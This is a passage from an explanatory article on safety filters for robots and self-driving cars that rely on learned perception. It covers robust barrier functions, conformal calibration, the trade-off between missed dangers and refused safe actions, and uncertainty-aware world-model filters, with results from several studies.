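The filter would brake at 3 m/s², less than half of full force. The earlier filter could only brake fully or do nothing.

### A margin for measurement error

Now suppose that the state could differ from the estimate by up to ε. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin to the rule:

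estimated rate of change of h − ε × (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ × |u|) ≥ −α × h

The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ describe how steeply three parts of the rule vary with the state: the change in h without any control, the limit αh, and the effect of the control u. Because of L₃, a stronger command can need a larger margin when its effect depends on something the filter knows only roughly.

If the car's speed reading is exact and only the gap reading is uncertain, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ equals α. The rule then subtracts ε metres from every gap reading.

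| Largest error in the gap | Braking starts at a reading of | Braking needed at a reading of 40 m |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 m | 48.6 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| 3 m | 51.6 m | 4.1 m/s² |
| 6 m | 54.6 m | 5.1 m/s² |
| 10 m | 58.6 m | 6.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 60.6 m | 7.2 m/s² |

In the last row, the required braking exceeds what the brakes can deliver. With a 12-metre error, the obstacle could be only 28 metres away, which may already be too close for the car to stop. The filter would have to start braking well before that point.

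Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle. In one test, they shifted the tilt reading by a constant amount. In another, a model trained on 800 images estimated the vehicle's position and tilt from a camera. The ordinary filter let the vehicle leave its safe range in both tests, and the robust filter kept it inside. In the camera test, the largest error under the robust filter was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 it allowed for, so the guarantee did not strictly apply.

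### Where the error limit comes from

A neural network's average error on test data doesn't supply such a limit. To get one for each state, Dean and colleagues assume that the error depends on how much training data lies nearby:

error ≤ Lγ + σ / √n

Here n is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the state, and L and σ are constants for the model and the noise in its data. Quadrupling the number of nearby examples halves the second term. Engineers should therefore collect the most data where a small error could be dangerous. The formula is a simplified model, and a real neural network may not follow it.

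A perception contract is a more general limit that specifies, for each true state, which outputs the perception system may produce under given conditions, such as certain kinds of weather. The perception system must produce only those outputs, and the controller must keep the system safe whichever of them it receives.

A moving car has only the perception system's output, not the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses the contract in reverse. For each output, the method estimates the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. For example, if the gap to the car ahead could be from 15 to 22 metres, the controller assumes 15.

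The researchers trained a network to produce these sets from about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states, collected in three hours of simulated driving. They then tested a cruise control that follows another car and keeps to its lane in 54 scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception. With camera-based perception, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in all 45 bad-weather scenarios. The correction kept 33 of those 45 (73%) safe, and they took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

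In the other 12, the true state lay outside the estimated set at some point. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so a run with 300 readings would include about 26 for which it did not. Many runs evidently stayed safe despite such errors, but the set is far from a limit on error that always holds.

The steering controller also made a large difference. With the correction, one controller was safe in all 15 of its bad-weather scenarios, and another in only 6 of 15. The 73% figure therefore depends on the choice of controllers as well as the method.

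### Conformal calibration

Engineers can often settle for a limit that holds most of the time. Conformal calibration sets a threshold from held-out data so that misses stay below a chosen rate. Mootz and colleagues used it to hold their maze filter to a miss rate of 2%:

1. They trained a classifier to give each proposed action a danger score.
2. They scored 598 dangerous actions that they had kept out of the training data.
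3. They sorted these scores and made the 11th lowest the threshold.
4. The filter refused any action that scored at or above the threshold.

If the next dangerous action comes from the same source as the 598, it is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. It gets through only if it ranks among the lowest 11, which has a probability of 11/599, or about 1.8%.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the classifier. A classifier that gave random scores would also meet the target, but it would refuse about 98% of all actions, including the safe ones. A better classifier typically refuses fewer safe actions at the same miss rate.

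Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most δ takes at least 1/δ − 1 dangerous examples, which is 49 for 2% and 999,999 for one in a million. The guarantee is an average over all dangerous cases, which is how this filter could meet it while missing 15% of the dangers caused by the block.

Calibration can also correct the description before the filter receives it. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) does this for a four-legged robot that crosses rooms full of chairs. A pretrained network draws a box around each chair it detects, but the boxes are often too small or in the wrong place. The researchers simulated 400 rooms and calculated how much they had to enlarge the boxes in each room to cover every visible chair. They then chose an enlargement that should be enough in at least 85% of new rooms.

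The result was a margin of 0.73 metres on every side of each box, which narrows a 1.8-metre gap to about 0.4 metres. The robot regained some space as it moved, because it treated a spot as occupied only if it was inside a box in every view so far.

In 30 real rooms with unfamiliar chairs, the robot stayed safe 90% of the time. With a more ordinary calibration, which enlarged the boxes by only 0.02 metres, it hit a chair in half the rooms.

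The ordinary calibration used average errors over a fixed mix of positions. But a robot chooses its route based on what it detects, so changing the boxes changes the route and the mix of positions from which the robot views chairs. In simulation, the rate of missed obstacles with this calibration exceeded the permitted rate at every setting the researchers tried. Dixit and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring the boxes to cover the chairs from all 2,000 positions that the robot's planner could use in a room.

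### The cost of lost information

Conformal calibration limits how often a filter lets dangerous actions through, but not how often it refuses safe ones. If the filter can't reliably distinguish the two, it has to refuse many safe actions to meet its target for missed dangerous ones.

Mootz and colleagues measure this with a quantity called overlap. They group similar inputs and actions into cells and consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous action, the filter can avoid a miss only by refusing all ten. The overlap is the share of safe actions in cells with at least one dangerous action. They prove that any such filter must refuse at least this share of safe actions to avoid every miss in the data.

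They compared the planner's summary of the maze, which omits the block's position, with the output of a separate encoder. The encoder received the same camera images but was trained only to distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's summary and 44–46% for the separate encoder. These figures depend on the size of the cells, so they are more useful for comparing inputs than as predictions.

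A real filter can refuse fewer actions because its classifier can separate cases within a cell. The table shows how many safe actions the calibrated filters refused.

| Permitted miss rate | Refused using planner's summary | Refused using separate encoder |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

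Changing the threshold reduces either misses or refusals but increases the other. Better information can reduce refusals without allowing more misses, at least when the permitted miss rate is low. With the separate encoder and a 2% miss rate, the ball reached its goal in 72% of the episodes where that was possible, compared with 39% with the planner's summary. The 72% rate was the same as with no filter. However, the ball hit a wall in 6% of episodes with the separate encoder, compared with 1% with the planner's summary.

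Adding safety labels to the training of the planner's own model barely helped. The filter still refused 31.8% of safe actions at the 2% level. In this experiment, the filter had to get the missing information through a separate channel.

A classifier's performance also depends on how well it uses the information it receives. A classifier that received the block's true position refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder.

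To compare filters fairly, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on one threshold. *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (Yang and Sibai, 2024) uses the chance that a random safe case scores higher for safety than a random unsafe one. By this measure, some filters that worked from camera images came close to or beat filters given the vehicles' true positions. The tests used recorded simulations, so the filters did not control a car.

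A separate encoder can't recover what the sensors never recorded. In the experiment with the pan of wax, Kim and colleagues estimated that colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was overheating, compared with 80% for infrared images.

Sometimes a sensor can detect an accident only after it has begun. In a second experiment, a robot tilted an opaque bottle full of rice, but its camera could not show whether the bottle was full or empty. For over half of the movements that caused a spill, a model using only the camera had estimated the chance of a spill at below 20%. When the robot also had a touch sensor on its finger, this happened for only one movement.

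Kim and colleagues found that using the extra sensor during training, or calibrating the filter's caution, can improve safety even if the robot later has only a colour camera. Both measures also made the robot more conservative.

### Filters that adjust their caution

The maze and wax filters are latent safety filters, which work from a learned, compressed state (the latent state) and use a world model, a network that predicts how this state will change. The world model can be confidently wrong about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car entering a forbidden area that was absent from the world model's training data. The model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place.

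Their filter treats unfamiliar predictions as dangerous. Several networks predict the next latent state, and if they disagree by more than a threshold, the filter treats the prediction as a failure it must avoid. Here, conformal calibration sets the threshold to limit false alarms in familiar situations. It can't limit misses in unfamiliar situations, because the researchers have no examples of such situations to calibrate with.

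The researchers tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Avoids unfamiliar predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Avoids all uncertain predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last version also reacted to ordinary randomness, such as noise. It failed slightly less often than the version above it, but left more than three times as many tasks unfinished.

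Disagreement among the networks is a useful warning only if they make different mistakes. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car in a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks made similar wrong predictions, so their disagreement stayed low until the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares each of the world model's predictions with the latent state inferred from the next observation. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then judges the planned action by the most dangerous state it finds within that radius. When the world model predicts badly, the radius grows, up to a cap, and the filter intervenes sooner.

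The adjustment follows a rule called adaptive conformal inference. In the tests, the target was for 20% of errors to fall outside the radius. Each error outside the radius moved the setting that controls it by 0.04 towards a larger, more cautious radius, and each error inside moved the setting by 0.01 towards a smaller one. These changes cancel out when 20% of errors fall outside.

The researchers tried this on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They made 480 runs across four filters by replaying recorded successes and failures. When the images were 10 steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the next best. In simulated tests with changed timing or delayed images, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures but often stalled, while the new filter completed more tasks.

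The accompanying theorem offers limited reassurance because it covers prediction errors, not accidents. With the settings from the simulated arm, it implies that in at least 95% of 100-step runs, no more than 47% of errors will fall outside the radius. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method reacts to errors only after they appear and gives no formal guarantee of safety. The method also works only if the observation reveals the mistake. If the encoder omits an obstacle from both the predicted and the inferred state, the two states can match perfectly, leaving the error undetected.

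### Missed objects and changed conditions

A margin doesn't help when perception misses an object entirely, because the error then has no limit. Dean and colleagues assume that the true state can always be recovered from the sensor readings, but it can't be if a pedestrian is hidden behind a van.

*Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) addresses part of this problem. Smaili and Berkane point out that classical barrier-function filters need the value of h everywhere, which a robot with limited sensors doesn't have. Their filter applies the rule gradually as an obstacle comes within sensing range, and they prove that this keeps the robot safe. The method handles obstacles that are too far away to detect, but not those within range that perception misses.

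Conformal calibration handles missed objects by counting them among the permitted failures. If the network draws no boxes in a room with a visible chair, no enlargement will cover the chair. The calibrated enlargement can still be 0.73 metres as long as these and other very difficult rooms make up no more than the permitted 15%. The guarantee still holds, but the robot has no protection from the missed chair. Dixit and colleagues also limit their guarantee to stationary obstacles.

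Calibration can fail when conditions change, even if the classifier stays the same. The filter in the earlier pedestrian table missed 5% of dangerous cases when a tenth of them involved winter clothes. It would miss about 36% if nine-tenths of them involved winter clothes. An attacker can cause a similar shift by choosing cases that the calibration data lacked.

Cao and Bansal warn that a filter's recovery actions may also lead the robot into situations missing from the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filter on random actions and have not yet extended the guarantee to actions that a planner proposes.

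Engineers can make the filter more cautious, but the downside depends on the system. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is better than a failure, because the robot can try again. That seems right for a robot arm that pauses beside a vase, but less so for a car that stops on a motorway.
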